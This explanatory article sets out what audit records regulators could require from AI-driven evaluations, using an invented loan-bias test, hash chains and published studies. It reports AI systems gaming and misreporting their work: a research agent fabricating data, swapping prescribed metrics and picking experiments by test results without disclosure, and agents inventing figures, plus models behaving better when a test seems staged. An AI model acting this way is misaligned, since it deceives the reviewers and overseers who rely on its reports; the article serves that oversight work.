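# Audit trails for AI-driven evaluations: what regulators could usefully require

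## What an AI-driven evaluation is and what record it leaves

An evaluation of an AI system is a test in which someone gives the system questions or staged situations and studies its responses, to find out what it can do or to look for bad behaviour such as lying. In an AI-driven evaluation, a second AI system does some or all of the planning, running, scoring and writing up. The main reason for handing over the work is volume, since few organisations have the staff to read all the transcripts a series of tests can produce. According to *Petri* (2025), the AI developer Anthropic's announcement of a testing tool of that name, there can be hundreds or thousands of transcripts, often tens of thousands of tokens long (a token is a short word or a piece of one).

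The subject is the system under test, and the evaluator is the AI system that tests it. The reviewer is the person who checks the resulting report for a regulator, an audit firm or the developer. Reviewers usually start after the tests are over, so they have only the record the evaluation left. What that record contains currently depends on who ran the evaluation. People who evaluate AI models told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards govern what goes into an evaluation report.

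### Five stages and their records

In an invented example, a lender uses a language model to decide on loan applications. The model reads a form with the applicant's income, debts, job, postcode and the sum requested, reasons in writing, and then produces a decision letter and a probability of refusal. The lender has to show that the model does not refuse people because of where they live, and gives the job to an AI evaluator. The evaluator writes 1,000 pairs of applications. The two applications in each pair differ only in postcode, with one applicant living in a poor district, Southside, and the other in a rich one, Northside. The model fails if its refusal rate is more than 2 percentage points higher for Southside applicants than for Northside applicants. It refuses 240 of the 1,000 Southside applications and 200 of the 1,000 Northside ones, a gap of 4 points, so it fails.

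The first stage is the plan, in which the evaluator states before testing what it will test, how, and what result would count as a failure. For the lender, the plan covers the paired design, the two districts and the 2-point limit. Nine countries and the European Union have endorsed guidance on this from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and treats preregistration (agreeing the design before collecting any data) as best practice. The guidance deals largely with automatically graded tests of capability and excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, such as the loan test.

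The run comes next and produces the run log, the machine record of inputs, outputs, tool calls, settings and errors. (A tool call is a request by the model to use other software, for example to search a database.) The lender's log would hold all 2,000 applications as the subject received them, the 2,000 replies, and every timeout. The Network also wants the model version, the company serving the model, the exact version of the test code, and a tag on each run to mark it as debugging, development or final test. Without that tag, a reviewer can't tell an abandoned trial from a result that somebody preferred not to report.

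Scoring turns outputs into labels or numbers. A simple rule can score multiple-choice answers. For free text such as a decision letter, evaluators often use an AI judge, a language model that assigns the labels or numbers. The lender's judge labels each letter as approved, refused or undecided. Its record consists of its instructions, the label for each letter and any reasons it wrote.

At the fourth stage, the evaluator tries to explain the result, which introduces two more kinds of record, reasoning traces and feature attributions. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes on its way to an answer or action. A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divide a model's output among its inputs, or among features inside the model (patterns of internal activity that researchers have matched to some concept). Suppose the loan model gives one Southside applicant a 35% probability of refusal,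 against an average of 22% over all 2,000 applications. An attribution might divide the 13-point difference so that debts add 9 points, the postcode adds 6, and income subtracts 2. A reasoning trace and a feature attribution for the same result may disagree.

The last stage is the write-up, and its useful record is a link from each claim in the report to the runs and scores behind it. Official guidance sometimes divides the process into fewer stages. The draft announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, has three sections: choosing objectives and tests, running them, and analysing and reporting. The finer division used here is more useful to a reviewer, because a score can be correct when its explanation is wrong, and a conclusion can overstate a correct explanation.

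An audit trail is a time-ordered record from which an outsider can reconstruct what happened and check that nobody altered it. The records described so far don't amount to one, even together. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the trail must combine technical events with human decisions that engineers' logs often omit, such as who approved a release or waived a check. The paper's example is a hypothetical bank chatbot that steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank must know which version of the model was live, under which settings, and who approved it. According to the paper, in many organisations these facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. The trail it proposes covers a model's whole life, from training data to monitoring after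 release, and an evaluation fills only a few of its entries.

### Whose trace is it?

In the loan test, both the subject and the evaluator write reasoning traces. The subject might write that the applicant's debts are high and that defaults are common in Southside, which is evidence about how the lender's model behaves. The evaluator might write that a letter saying "we cannot proceed at this time" leaves the matter open, and so label it undecided. The evaluator's trace is evidence about how it reached the verdict, and here it exposes a mistake, since the applicant didn't get the loan.

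If a report prints a passage headed "reasoning" without naming the system that wrote it, a reviewer may confuse the evaluator's trace with the subject's. The reviewer could then wrongly take a careful trace from the evaluator as evidence that the loan model ignored the postcode, or a trace from the loan model that never mentions postcodes as evidence that the evaluator counted the refusals properly. Either trace may also be unfaithful, which is researchers' term for a trace that doesn't reflect what actually produced the output. The Network makes the same distinction between evaluator and subject when it asks evaluators to keep both "task logs" of the model performing the tasks and "judge logs" of the AI judge assessing its outputs.

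Two logs are not enough when the evaluator also steers the test, as it does in Petri. A researcher gives Petri a seed instruction, a plain-language description of a situation to try out. An auditor model then invents the setting and tools, plays the other characters and talks with the subject over many turns. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. In Petri's first published trial, Anthropic ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models. Anthropic has since used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to test whether models would sabotage AI research. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic transferred Petri to an evaluation nonprofit in May.

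Petri's evaluator is therefore either two models, one as auditor and one as judge, or one model in both roles. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 in both, over 1,500 audits for each version of the subject. Anthropic tried all 25 auditor-judge combinations of five models and found slight evidence that some judges favoured models from their own family, so a reviewer needs to know which model did which job.

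The record also needs to cover the auditor's actions, because they affect how the subject behaves. When an approach fails, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another, so a single audit may contain several branches. A transcript of only the last branch would not show how many attempts it took to get the bad behaviour. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) turned rollback off so that each transcript would contain only one branch. Background material given to the auditor can also affect the results. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), giving the auditor a codebase in some cases reduced the behaviour that the audit was trying to draw out. The auditor has to build its scenarios from scratch, so they can seem contrived. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) puts this weakness first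 among the limits of such tools. A subject that notices that a scenario is contrived may behave better than it would in use. Anthropic's transcript viewer shows each run from the point of view of the auditor, the subject and an outside observer.

### The errors a reviewer has to find

A record is worth keeping if it lets a reviewer catch mistakes that don't show in the report. The table shows the five most important kinds of mistake, each as a variation on the invented loan test.

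| Error | In the loan test | Where it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong test chosen | All the applicants have such high incomes that the subject refuses almost nobody, whatever the postcode | The plan, and the applications themselves |
| Run failed or altered | Sixty Southside applications time out, and the evaluator counts them as not refused | The run log |
| Output wrongly scored | The judge labels polite refusals "undecided" | The letters, set beside the judge's labels |
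| Conclusion not supported by the scores | The report calls a 4-point gap "no meaningful difference" | The plan's 2-point limit, set beside the scores |
| Unfavourable runs left out | The evaluator tries four pairs of districts and reports the pair with the smallest gap | A complete list of runs |

AI systems do make mistakes of this sort. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied two programs, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, that carry a research project from first idea to finished paper. These programs write machine-learning papers rather than evaluation reports, but they also choose tests, run them, score them and select what to publish. The researchers invented a puzzle task so that neither program could have been trained on it.

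Agent Laboratory was asked to pick four test sets from a list of twenty. It took the first four in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, although the order of the list changed each time. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers when its prompt included the best known score for each set, compared with 18.0% when the prompt left those scores out.

Luo and colleagues found altered runs almost by accident. To test whether the programs would peek at the test data, they had corrupted 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that an accuracy above 80% or 70%, respectively, would indicate peeking. Three runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% because the program had used a subset of the data or data it had made up, not because it had peeked. The finished papers sometimes failed to mention this. The program also at times replaced the prescribed measures of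 success with its own.

To test for selective reporting, the researchers took sets of five candidate experiments and reversed their test results, so that the candidate with the worst training and validation figures had the best test figures. The AI Scientist v2 chose that candidate in 49% of 200 trials, and never when the test results were left unchanged. The researchers did not check whether conclusions went beyond what the scores supported.

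An AI classifier that saw only the paper was right 51% of the time about whether a project had these faults, about what guessing would achieve on a balanced sample. With logs and code, its accuracy rose to 74%, but it still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. The reviewer was a language model, so these figures don't carry over to a regulator's staff.

### A real case: auditing data brokers

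*On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) gives the fullest published account of an AI evaluator working on the kind of question a regulator asks. It describes an AI agent that looked for dark patterns, interface designs that mislead or obstruct the user. California law entitles consumers to see the personal data that companies hold on them, and it requires data brokers, the firms that trade in such data, to offer a way to ask. The agent, which was built on GPT-5 and operated a web browser, worked through the request process on 456 brokers' sites and stopped before submitting anything. The subject of each evaluation was a website, which left no trace of its own that could be confused with the evaluator's. The researchers wrote the plan and the paper, while the agent ran the checks, scored them and explained its findings.

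It saved screenshots, page code, session video, extracted text and its reasoning steps. For every site, it also filled in a structured form marking each of eight dark patterns as present or absent. For each pattern it reported, it gave the path and page elements that revealed the pattern, an explanation and a confidence score.

To measure accuracy, the researchers first examined 100 of the sites by hand. These hand labels are themselves somewhat unreliable. On the first 20 sites, two annotators scored only 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. After discussing their differences, they scored 0.74 on the next 20, and one of them then labelled the remaining 60 alone.

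Given only instructions and definitions, the agent classified 70.8% of cases correctly. Telling it to act as an auditor lowered its accuracy to 63.6%, because it raised too many false alarms. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy to 86.7%. With these additions, 88.0% of the patterns it reported were real, and it found 74.4% of those that existed. Its detection rate varied widely by type of pattern. It caught 90.9% of the cases where a site added needless steps, but only 40.5% of those where a site hid information. Some of the worked examples were abstracted from the same 100 sites, so the 86.7% figure probably overstates the agent's accuracy.

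The explanations scored 98.5%, but Sun and colleagues graded an explanation only where the agent had correctly found a pattern. It is still unknown how convincing the explanations are when the agent is wrong, which is the case a reviewer most needs to know about.

The run log also mattered because the browser software's own success flag missed many failures. The flag reported 95% of workflows complete on the hand-labelled sites and 89% on the rest. When the researchers also counted the failures that the agent described in its reports, the figures fell to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall. A reviewer who saw only the flag would have counted dozens of unfinished checks as finished. Crashes, timeouts and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused about half of the failures. All the accuracy figures cover only completed workflows on the 100 hand-labelled sites, since the right answers for the other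 356 are unknown.

The agent cost about $0.52 per broker, or about $240 for all 456 at that rate. Sun and colleagues recommend using such agents for triage. The agent flags suspect sites and gathers the evidence, and people decide the borderline cases. This is sound advice for the flagged sites, since nearly nine in ten flags were correct. It is weaker for sites where the agent finds nothing, because it missed a quarter of the patterns and didn't finish checking about one site in five. A regulator who used it this way would have to have people check the unfinished sites and a sample of those where the agent found nothing.

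## Plans and run logs: what was to be tested and what was done

A reviewer can spot an unfinished check or a missing run only by comparing the run log with the plan. This comparison is useless if the evaluator wrote the plan after seeing the results, because the evaluator could have written it to match the log.

### What a plan has to fix

Someone could turn the lender's failed test into a pass by raising the limit from 2 points to 5, dropping some of the worst pairs, or rerunning the test until a smaller gap came up. An evaluator may do this honestly, taking the bad result as a sign that the test is broken and needs repair. Either way, the finished report may not mention the change. A plan fixed beforehand exposes it if the plan states the following.

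| The plan states | In the loan test | What a later change could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The model doesn't refuse people because they live in Southside | A retreat to a narrower claim, for example about high earners only |
| Test set | The 1,000 pairs, in a file with a version number | Pairs dropped after the replies came in |
| Settings | Model version, instructions, degree of randomness, time limit | A switch to settings that produce fewer refusals |
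| Number of runs | One run over all the pairs | Repeated attempts |
| Scoring rule | Any letter that doesn't grant the loan is a refusal | Polite refusals moved to "undecided" |
| Failure threshold | A gap of more than 2 points | A limit of 5 points |
| Handling of deviations | Each change gets an entry with its time, reason and author | Repairs that nobody mentions |

The number of runs is easy to leave out of a plan. Suppose a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing any one run by luck. If the evaluator runs the test five times with fresh applications and reports the best result, the chance of a pass rises to 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Even if the log shows all five runs, a reviewer can't tell whether the evaluator intended to do five unless the plan gave a number.

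The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of model. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a software library for evaluating AI systems, and reports a test in which three models labelled 100 short texts as positive or negative. Llama-2-13b-chat scored 58% when its whole reply had to match the correct label, apart from small differences in formatting. The same replies scored 91% when the software first extracted the label from the surrounding words. The top-ranked model also changed, although the differences between the three models under the second rule were not statistically significant. Both rules are defensible, so an evaluator that chose between them after the run could decide whether Llama-2-13b-chat met a pass mark of 80%.

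Plans also change for good reasons, so the last row of the table matters as much as the others. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) tested five models on nine tasks, using a system built under an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology. They had planned to include Gemini 2.5 Pro, but their account had no free quota for it, so they used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, which came last. They also doubled the length limit on the AI judge's replies, because the old limit had cut off long assessments, and fixed a bug that could make the software skip a model's remaining tasks after one failed.

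They deserve credit for disclosing all this. But the paper gives no dates for the corrections and no scores from before them, so a reader can't tell whether the corrections changed anyone's result. A proper deviation entry would record the old and new settings and list the affected runs.

### What One-Eval and AgentAudit store

One-Eval, a system built mainly at Peking University, turns a plain-language request into a test plan. In a worked example in *One-Eval* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a user wants to check general knowledge and some light reasoning. The system proposes several benchmarks (standard public test sets), with reasons, and the user approves or edits the list. One-Eval then finds the exact dataset behind each name, downloads it, and identifies the columns that hold the questions and the correct answers.

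For each run, One-Eval stores the benchmark plan, the final set of benchmarks, the configuration decisions for each benchmark and the reasons for them, and a trace for every test question. A reviewer can compare the plan with the final set to see whether a benchmark was dropped. Public datasets are usually divided into parts, and evaluators conventionally test on the part labelled "test". TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, has no such part, so One-Eval used the one labelled "validation" and recorded why. Without that entry, a reviewer might suspect that the evaluator had picked whichever part gave the better score.

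Configuration goes wrong often enough to need checking. Shen and colleagues gave One-Eval 100 requests and stopped each run before testing any model. One-Eval found at least one suitable benchmark for 99 requests, but it also got the part, version and columns right for only 85. The other 14 had errors that would have crashed the run or produced meaningless scores. A meaningless score is harder to notice than a crash because it may look like any other score. A reviewer would find the cause in the stored record of which column was used for what.

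However, One-Eval's record is not a full plan, because the list of what it stores includes neither a failure threshold nor a number of runs. It is also unclear when the system chooses its measures of success. Shen and colleagues describe this as part of the stage that follows the run, yet in the trial of 100 requests it came before any run. An evaluator that can choose the measure after seeing the outputs can pick one that makes the results look good. Users can also revise their request and get a new plan as often as they like, so a reviewer would need the approved version, timestamped before the first run.

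AgentAudit's trace covers the run itself in more detail. It records:

- the model, the user's original request and the prompt the model actually received
- the model's plan or reasoning, where available
- the tools it chose, the arguments it passed to them (the information a tool needs to do its job) and their responses
- changes in the simulated environment, and any intermediate observations
- the correct answers, which the model never sees, and the model's final reply.

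Each event has a timestamp. Much of the value comes from comparing one field with another. A difference between the original request and the prompt received may mean that an attacker added instructions along the way. In one of Nag and colleagues' examples, a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, so the agent made the figure up. In another, the cheapest flight costs ₹5,000, but an attacker has altered the tool so that it returns ₹8,000, and the agent reports that price. Both final replies give a wrong price, and the tool's response shows which component failed.

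AgentAudit needs access to an agent's full trace. Some commercial agents expose only part of it, so AgentAudit can't assess their planning, their memory or the arguments they passed to tools.

### How a missing field makes a score uncheckable

AuditKIT can score records saved by other software, and Arora and colleagues list what each kind of record allows. One kind is an evaluation report that kept the agent's answers and the names of the tools it called, but not the arguments passed to them. If the lender's model looked up a credit file before each of 2,000 decisions, a log of tool names would show "credit lookup" 2,000 times, even if the model had opened the wrong person's file every time.

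From such a report, AuditKIT can still compare the tool names with the expected ones, check the calls against the list of available tools, and use an AI judge to assess whether the task looks complete. It can't check whether the arguments were correct or whether the agent made the same call twice. If the original evaluator published a score for correct arguments, a reviewer couldn't verify it from the report.

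AuditKIT marks such scores as "unscored" and leaves them out of averages, where other software might enter a zero. The choice can make a large difference. Suppose that 60 of the 1,000 Southside applications time out and the model refuses 226 of the remaining 940. Counting the timeouts as approvals gives a refusal rate of 22.6%, which is 2.6 points above Northside's 20%. Counting them as refusals gives 28.6%, a gap of 8.6 points. Marking them as unscored and leaving them out, as AuditKIT does, gives 24%, a gap of 4 points.

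AuditKIT's developers had missing data themselves. In one study they compared slimmed-down versions of a model with the original, but kept only the ratios, not the original's scores. They concede that the original may have done little better than guessing, in which case the ratios mean very little. In the study of 100 short texts, they kept each model's total but not its score on each text, so they couldn't use the statistical test that suits such data, which compares two models text by text.

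If the loan test's log gave only the totals, 240 and 200 refusals, a reviewer couldn't tell how they arose. The model could have refused only the Southside applicant in 40 pairs, never refused only the Northside one, and treated both alike in the other 960. If the postcode made no difference, such a one-sided split would almost never occur. But the model could also have refused only the Southside applicant in 240 pairs and only the Northside one in 200. Chance alone would produce an imbalance at least that large about 6% of the time.

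### Detecting later edits with a hash chain

Someone can still edit a complete log afterwards. The usual safeguard relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and any change gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash under SHA-256, the function Ojewale and colleagues use in their open-source audit-trail software.

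In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ r_i)

Here r_i is the i-th record, h_(i−1) is the previous entry's hash, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining end to end. The first entry has no previous hash, so it uses an agreed starting value.

Real hashes are unreadable, so this example uses a toy version. It starts from 0 and makes each hash by multiplying the previous one by 3, adding the record, and keeping the last two digits. The records are the numbers of refusals in the first three batches of 100 Southside applications. After the run, someone changes the second record from 26 to 19.

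| Entry | Original record | Original hash | Edited record | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| 2 | 26 | 95 | 19 | 88 |
| 3 | 22 | 07 | 22 | 86 |

If the forger doesn't change the hashes, a reviewer who recomputes them gets 88 at entry 2, where the log has 95. If the forger also changes that hash to 88, the mismatch moves to entry 3. To hide the edit, the forger has to change every later hash too.

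Unfortunately, a forger who controls the whole file can do that, because the formula is public and a computer can rehash a few thousand entries almost instantly. The doctored log would then pass the check. To prevent this, the last hash has to be kept somewhere the forger can't change it. A time-stamping authority is an outside service that receives a hash, adds the time and signs the two together, without seeing the log. If it had signed the toy log's final 07 on the day of the run, a log ending in 86 could not be the same log.

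Outside timestamps also guard against entries cut from the end. If someone deletes the last 50 entries from a plain hash chain, the rest still form a valid chain, and only an outside copy of the final hash, or of the number of entries, reveals the loss. Ojewale and colleagues write that recomputing the chain confirms that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too strong for a plain chain.

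The same method can establish the date of a plan. The evaluator makes the plan the first record and has its hash timestamped before testing starts.

### A draft format, and what no format can prove

There is no agreed format for logs of this kind. One proposal for logging AI agents, *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), combines a hash chain with optional signatures and outside timestamps. Sharif calls it a standard, but it is only a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards and accepts proposals from anyone. The IETF's official page for the first version, from March 2026, lists it as an individual submission with no intended status as an IETF publication. The second version, from August, expires in February 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

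It also has competitors, including another IETF draft that proposes an architecture in which each system an agent deals with produces audit records. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, a request for a meeting on the subject, lists a data model for records among the things still needed. A regulator could borrow ideas from these texts, but shouldn't cite any of them as settled practice.

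Two of Sharif's ideas suit evaluations well. The first is to note whether each record was written before, during or after the action it describes. If the loan evaluator logs each application before sending it and each reply on arrival, an application with no reply is easy to spot. The second is to have a separate component, such as a gateway that carries all the agent's traffic, write the log. Sharif treats logs that an agent writes about itself as weaker evidence, since the agent could leave things out.

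The format is less suitable in another respect because, to protect privacy, it forbids raw inputs, outputs, tool arguments and reasoning in the log and stores only their hashes. If the lender later produces a decision letter, the hash can confirm that it is the original. But a reviewer can't score a hash, so the log alone would be even less useful than one with only tool names. Sharif allows a separate store for the raw data, and an evaluation would need one. The format also lets an operator erase a record and leave a marker with the old hash in its place, so that the chain still passes its check. This is meant for requests to delete personal data, but an operator could also use it to remove an embarrassing reply, so a reviewer should count the markers and ask about each.

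Even an intact hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. It would have preserved the false success flags in Sun and colleagues' audit of data brokers.

It also cannot show that the log includes every run. In Sharif's format, each session has its own chain, so an evaluator could test four pairs of districts in four sessions and hand over only the session with the smallest gap, and its chain would be flawless. Timestamped plans have the same weakness, because a timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain time, not that it was the only one. An evaluator could have plans with limits of 2, 3 and 5 points timestamped and later produce whichever suits the result. The remedy has to come from outside the log. For example, the evaluator could send the plan to the reviewer before the run, or the reviewer could ask the company serving the model how many calls it received.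 If the log shows 2,000 calls and the company counted 8,000, the other 6,000 need an explanation.

### The rest of the model's history

Even with a good record of one evaluation, a reviewer can't tell whether the lender is using the model that was tested. Checking that requires linking the evaluation to the rest of the model's history. Ojewale and colleagues divide that history into five stages and set out what to log at each.

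| Stage | What to log |
|---|---|
| Building the base model | Sources and licences of the training data, filtering, training settings, the tests used to justify release |
| Choosing a base model | Exact version, where it came from, licence limits, intended and excluded uses, who is responsible |
| Adapting and evaluating it | Data or instructions used, test results and what they covered, known limitations, the decision to release |
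| Deployment | Which version went live, where and when, with which settings, who can change it or roll it back |
| Monitoring | Repeated checks, complaints, incidents, and the reason and approval for each update |

Human decisions get their own entries. An approval authorises a step, a waiver permits a departure from the usual controls for a limited time or purpose, and an attestation is a signed-off statement, for example that an evaluation was complete. Each of these entries records the person responsible and the reasons. All entries also carry identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment they concern. A reviewer could use these to find that the lender tested version 3 in May but has been running version 4 since July. Software could also enforce simple rules, such as requiring approval before a high-risk system is deployed.

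The framework is a proposal with a small working demonstration. Ojewale and colleagues have not yet studied how auditors or regulators would use such a trail. They also stress that it records the order of events but not their causes. In one of their invented cases, a hospital uses a model to draft visit notes, and some patients' follow-up care comes late. The trail might show that the hospital changed the model's instructions a week before the delays began. Someone would still have to review the patients' charts to find out whether the change caused the delays.

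### Replaying a record and reproducing a result

Replaying a record means going back through the stored inputs and outputs and, if necessary, scoring them again, whereas reproducing a result means running the test again and getting a similar one. AuditKIT and AgentAudit both support replay, which takes little effort because the subject of the test doesn't have to do anything.

AgentAudit's own results show why a reviewer might want the saved traces. On a trip-planning task used as a control, with no attack in it, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 and 90 out of 100. Yet the system labelled both "unsafe compliance", its term for knowingly carrying out a malicious instruction. Anyone with the traces could read what the two agents did and correct either the label or the score.

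Replaying stored outputs can't reveal whether they were invented or whether a result was a fluke. Checking for either requires a new run. Luo and colleagues found that The AI Scientist v2 sometimes made up data, and replaying the stored figures in those cases would have given the same accuracy as before.

The same model may give different results when it is run again. Arora and colleagues asked nine models from the company Cohere one factual question in five languages, running them with several software packages and with random variation in the replies switched off. Tiny Aya Fire got three of the five right with one package and four with another, and North Micro Vision Instruct got three and five. In one setup, exact matching rejected a reply because of a stray formatting marker at the end. Five questions are too few to judge the quality of the models, but the differences show that a log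 has to include the name and version of the software that ran the model. AuditKIT gives each configuration a fingerprint, a hash of the model's identity, the data, the scoring and the settings. Its developers warn that this is "not a reproducibility certificate", because two runs with the same fingerprint can still give different results.

A reviewer can at least keep a copy of an open-weight model, since anyone can download its files. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers can only send it text and receive replies. The provider may update the model or the software around it, and eventually retires old versions. After that, no outsider can repeat the test. One-Eval's saved settings and datasets would let a reviewer reuse the questions but wouldn't restore the model that answered them.

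A reviewer who wants to reproduce part of an evaluation of a hosted model therefore has to do it while that version is still available. Once it is gone, only replay is possible, which requires the full text of the inputs and outputs. A second run of the loan test on the same version would rarely give exactly 240 and 200 refusals, so the plan should also specify how large a difference would count as a failure to reproduce the result.

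## Scores given by AI judges and the evidence behind them

If a reviewer rescores stored outputs and gets the same score, this shows only that the scoring is consistent. The judge may have misread the same outputs both times. To check for such errors, the reviewer needs to know how each output got its label and which words the label is based on.

### From transcript to label

Evaluators produce labels in two main ways. The first is a rule-based detector, a short program that searches the record for a pattern. In the loan test, it might label a letter "refused" whenever the word "decline" appears. Anyone can read the rule, and it gives the same result every time, but this rule would mislabel a letter that grants the loan and declines a request for a lower rate.

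An AI judge receives the transcript with written instructions, often including a rubric (a list of criteria and the marks allowed for each). It writes a verdict, and software extracts the label. *Agentic CLEAR* (Yehudai, Eden and Shmueli-Scheuer, 2026) describes a tool from IBM Research whose judge assesses each run in three ways. It scores every step for qualities such as correctness and completeness, scores the run as a whole, then draws up criteria for the task and checks whether the run met them. The judge writes a short justification before each score. The tool groups the criticisms into recurring problems and links each problem to the steps or runs that triggered it.

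The links are needed because judges differ. When the researchers gave the same runs to GPT-5 and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, they got different diagnoses. The open-weight model tended to report general faults such as redundant searches, while GPT-5 more often reported specific errors of logic or checking. A reviewer with only the two lists couldn't tell which to believe, but with the links they can open the relevant step and check it.

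For the loan test, a usable entry would give the label "undecided" alongside the sentence "we cannot proceed at this time". A reviewer can then see within seconds that the label is wrong. Without the sentence, the reviewer has to read the whole letter, and most reviewers won't read a whole transcript of tens of thousands of tokens. Some labels are based on something missing from the record, such as an agent's check of the applicant's income. There is then no passage to quote, so the report should state what the judge or detector looked for and which part of the record it covered.

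### Labels that follow the rule but misdescribe the run

A detector can apply its rule correctly and still mislead. Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) showed this in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, using runs in which they knew exactly what had happened. They gave eight models school arithmetic problems and a calculator, and made about 15% of the calculator's answers slightly wrong without warning the models, for example by adding 1 or swapping two digits. Each model attempted 500 problems twice, giving up to 1,000 records per model.

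One detector compared the final answer with the correct answer. A second recorded a re-check if the model sent the same calculation to the calculator again. A third searched the later steps for the false value to check whether the error had spread.

In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 instead, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the mistake, and got the right answer. The detectors recorded that the answer was correct, that the error had not spread and that the model had not re-checked the result. Each label was right by its own rule. But a report that gave only the re-check label would suggest that the model accepts whatever its tools return, although it had rejected the calculator's result. A report that gave only the correct answer would not show that rejection. Silent corrections like this made up 10% of the decidable cases for one model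 and 85% for another. These shares are approximate because the researchers identified silent corrections partly by searching for keywords.

The re-check detector also credited models with checks they hadn't made. It counted any repeated calculation as a check, even when the model was stuck in a loop. One of the researchers reviewed 90 records from a smaller pilot, 81 of which had a comparable re-check label. The researcher disagreed with the label in 14 of the 81, and in 12 of those the detector had credited a check that the researcher did not. Agreement was therefore 83%, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.29 because so few runs contained any real checking. Two annotators who couldn't see the automatic labels also had a kappa of only 0.29 with each other. Part of the problem is therefore that people don't reliably agree on whether a run contains a check, so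 their labels can't serve as a firm standard for the detector.

Results also changed with the version of the detector. After a first round of human review, Adeniji and colleagues improved the detector that traced the false value and rescored the same pilot records. For one model, the number of cases the detector couldn't classify fell from 56 of 155 to 6.

Other errors came from the software around the model. In a second task, gpt-oss-20b was given chemistry questions and lookup tools, but the server failed to recognise many of its tool calls and returned them as plain text. The model scored 52% if every run that ended without an answer counted as wrong, and 97% over the runs that the server handled properly.

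In the arithmetic task, three models repeated between 41% and 70% of the calculations that the calculator had got wrong. In the chemistry task, where they couldn't work out the numbers themselves, no model repeated any. A report that says a model verifies its results should therefore name the tool and the task.

The researchers propose that every label come with its evidence and with notes on whether the detector's question applied to the run and whether anything cut the run short. In the loan test, for example, an application that timed out produced no letter, so the question of whether the letter is a refusal doesn't apply. The researchers would also keep any human correction beside the original label. The detectors in this study were the researchers' own simple rules, so their error rates are weak evidence about those of other detectors. But the same kinds of error are likely to recur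 wherever programs label transcripts.

### Problems the rubric has no place for

An AI judge can detect things that no rule was written for, but it can record only what the rubric allows. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an ordering assistant that their company, Lumivate, runs for a coffee brand in Singapore. An AI judge marked each conversation for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automatic pass-or-fail check reported no failures, but people who read the same conversations confirmed 23 defects.

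The judge had described many such problems in its free-text notes. In a set of 220 conversations, 114 notes described a fault in how the assistant confirmed orders or kept track of the cart. The judge classified 113 of them under brand voice, the loosest of its three criteria, so a reviewer who saw only the scores would have diagnosed a problem of tone. None of the notes affected the pass-or-fail check, which showed no problem because the company had built it to respond only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. This is one company's account of one product, so the numbers may not apply elsewhere, but it gives reviewers a good reason to ask for the judge's notes as well as its scores.

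It also shows that one quoted passage is sometimes not enough evidence for a label. In one conversation, the customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and tells the assistant to confirm the order anyway. Judging the reply requires comparing the cart, the allergy and the confirmation, so the label would have to cite all the turns involved.

### Links that lead to a wrong entry

In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built an AI agent that reviews scientific papers and keeps a log as it reads. The log holds claims from the paper, open questions and notes, each with the section it came from. The software rejects any strength or weakness in the finished review that doesn't cite at least one log entry, but a claim with a citation can still be false.

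Two people then checked 120 points from reviews of 30 papers, along with the 172 log entries these points cited. The cited entries supported 118 of the points (98.3%), and 87.2% of the entries were true to the paper. But 17 of the 118 supported points rested on an entry that misrepresented the paper, so only 84.2% of the 120 points passed both tests. A reviewer who checked the points only against the log would have missed those 17.

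Some of the faulty entries took a number from the wrong row or column of a table. Others had the right number but added an explanation that wasn't in the paper. The links didn't prevent these errors, but a person could find them by following the links from the point to the entry and then to the paper. In the loan test, the claim of 240 Southside refusals might link to a summary that the judge wrote. The claim and the summary would match even if the judge had miscounted, so the chain of links has to end at the subject's own letters.

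Links also can't show what the evaluator overlooked. Fang and colleagues ran their agent on 115 papers, each with one logical error planted in it. Its reviews mentioned 27% of the errors, the best result among the systems they compared. In some cases the agent recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. A reviewer should therefore also check the log for findings that are missing from the report.

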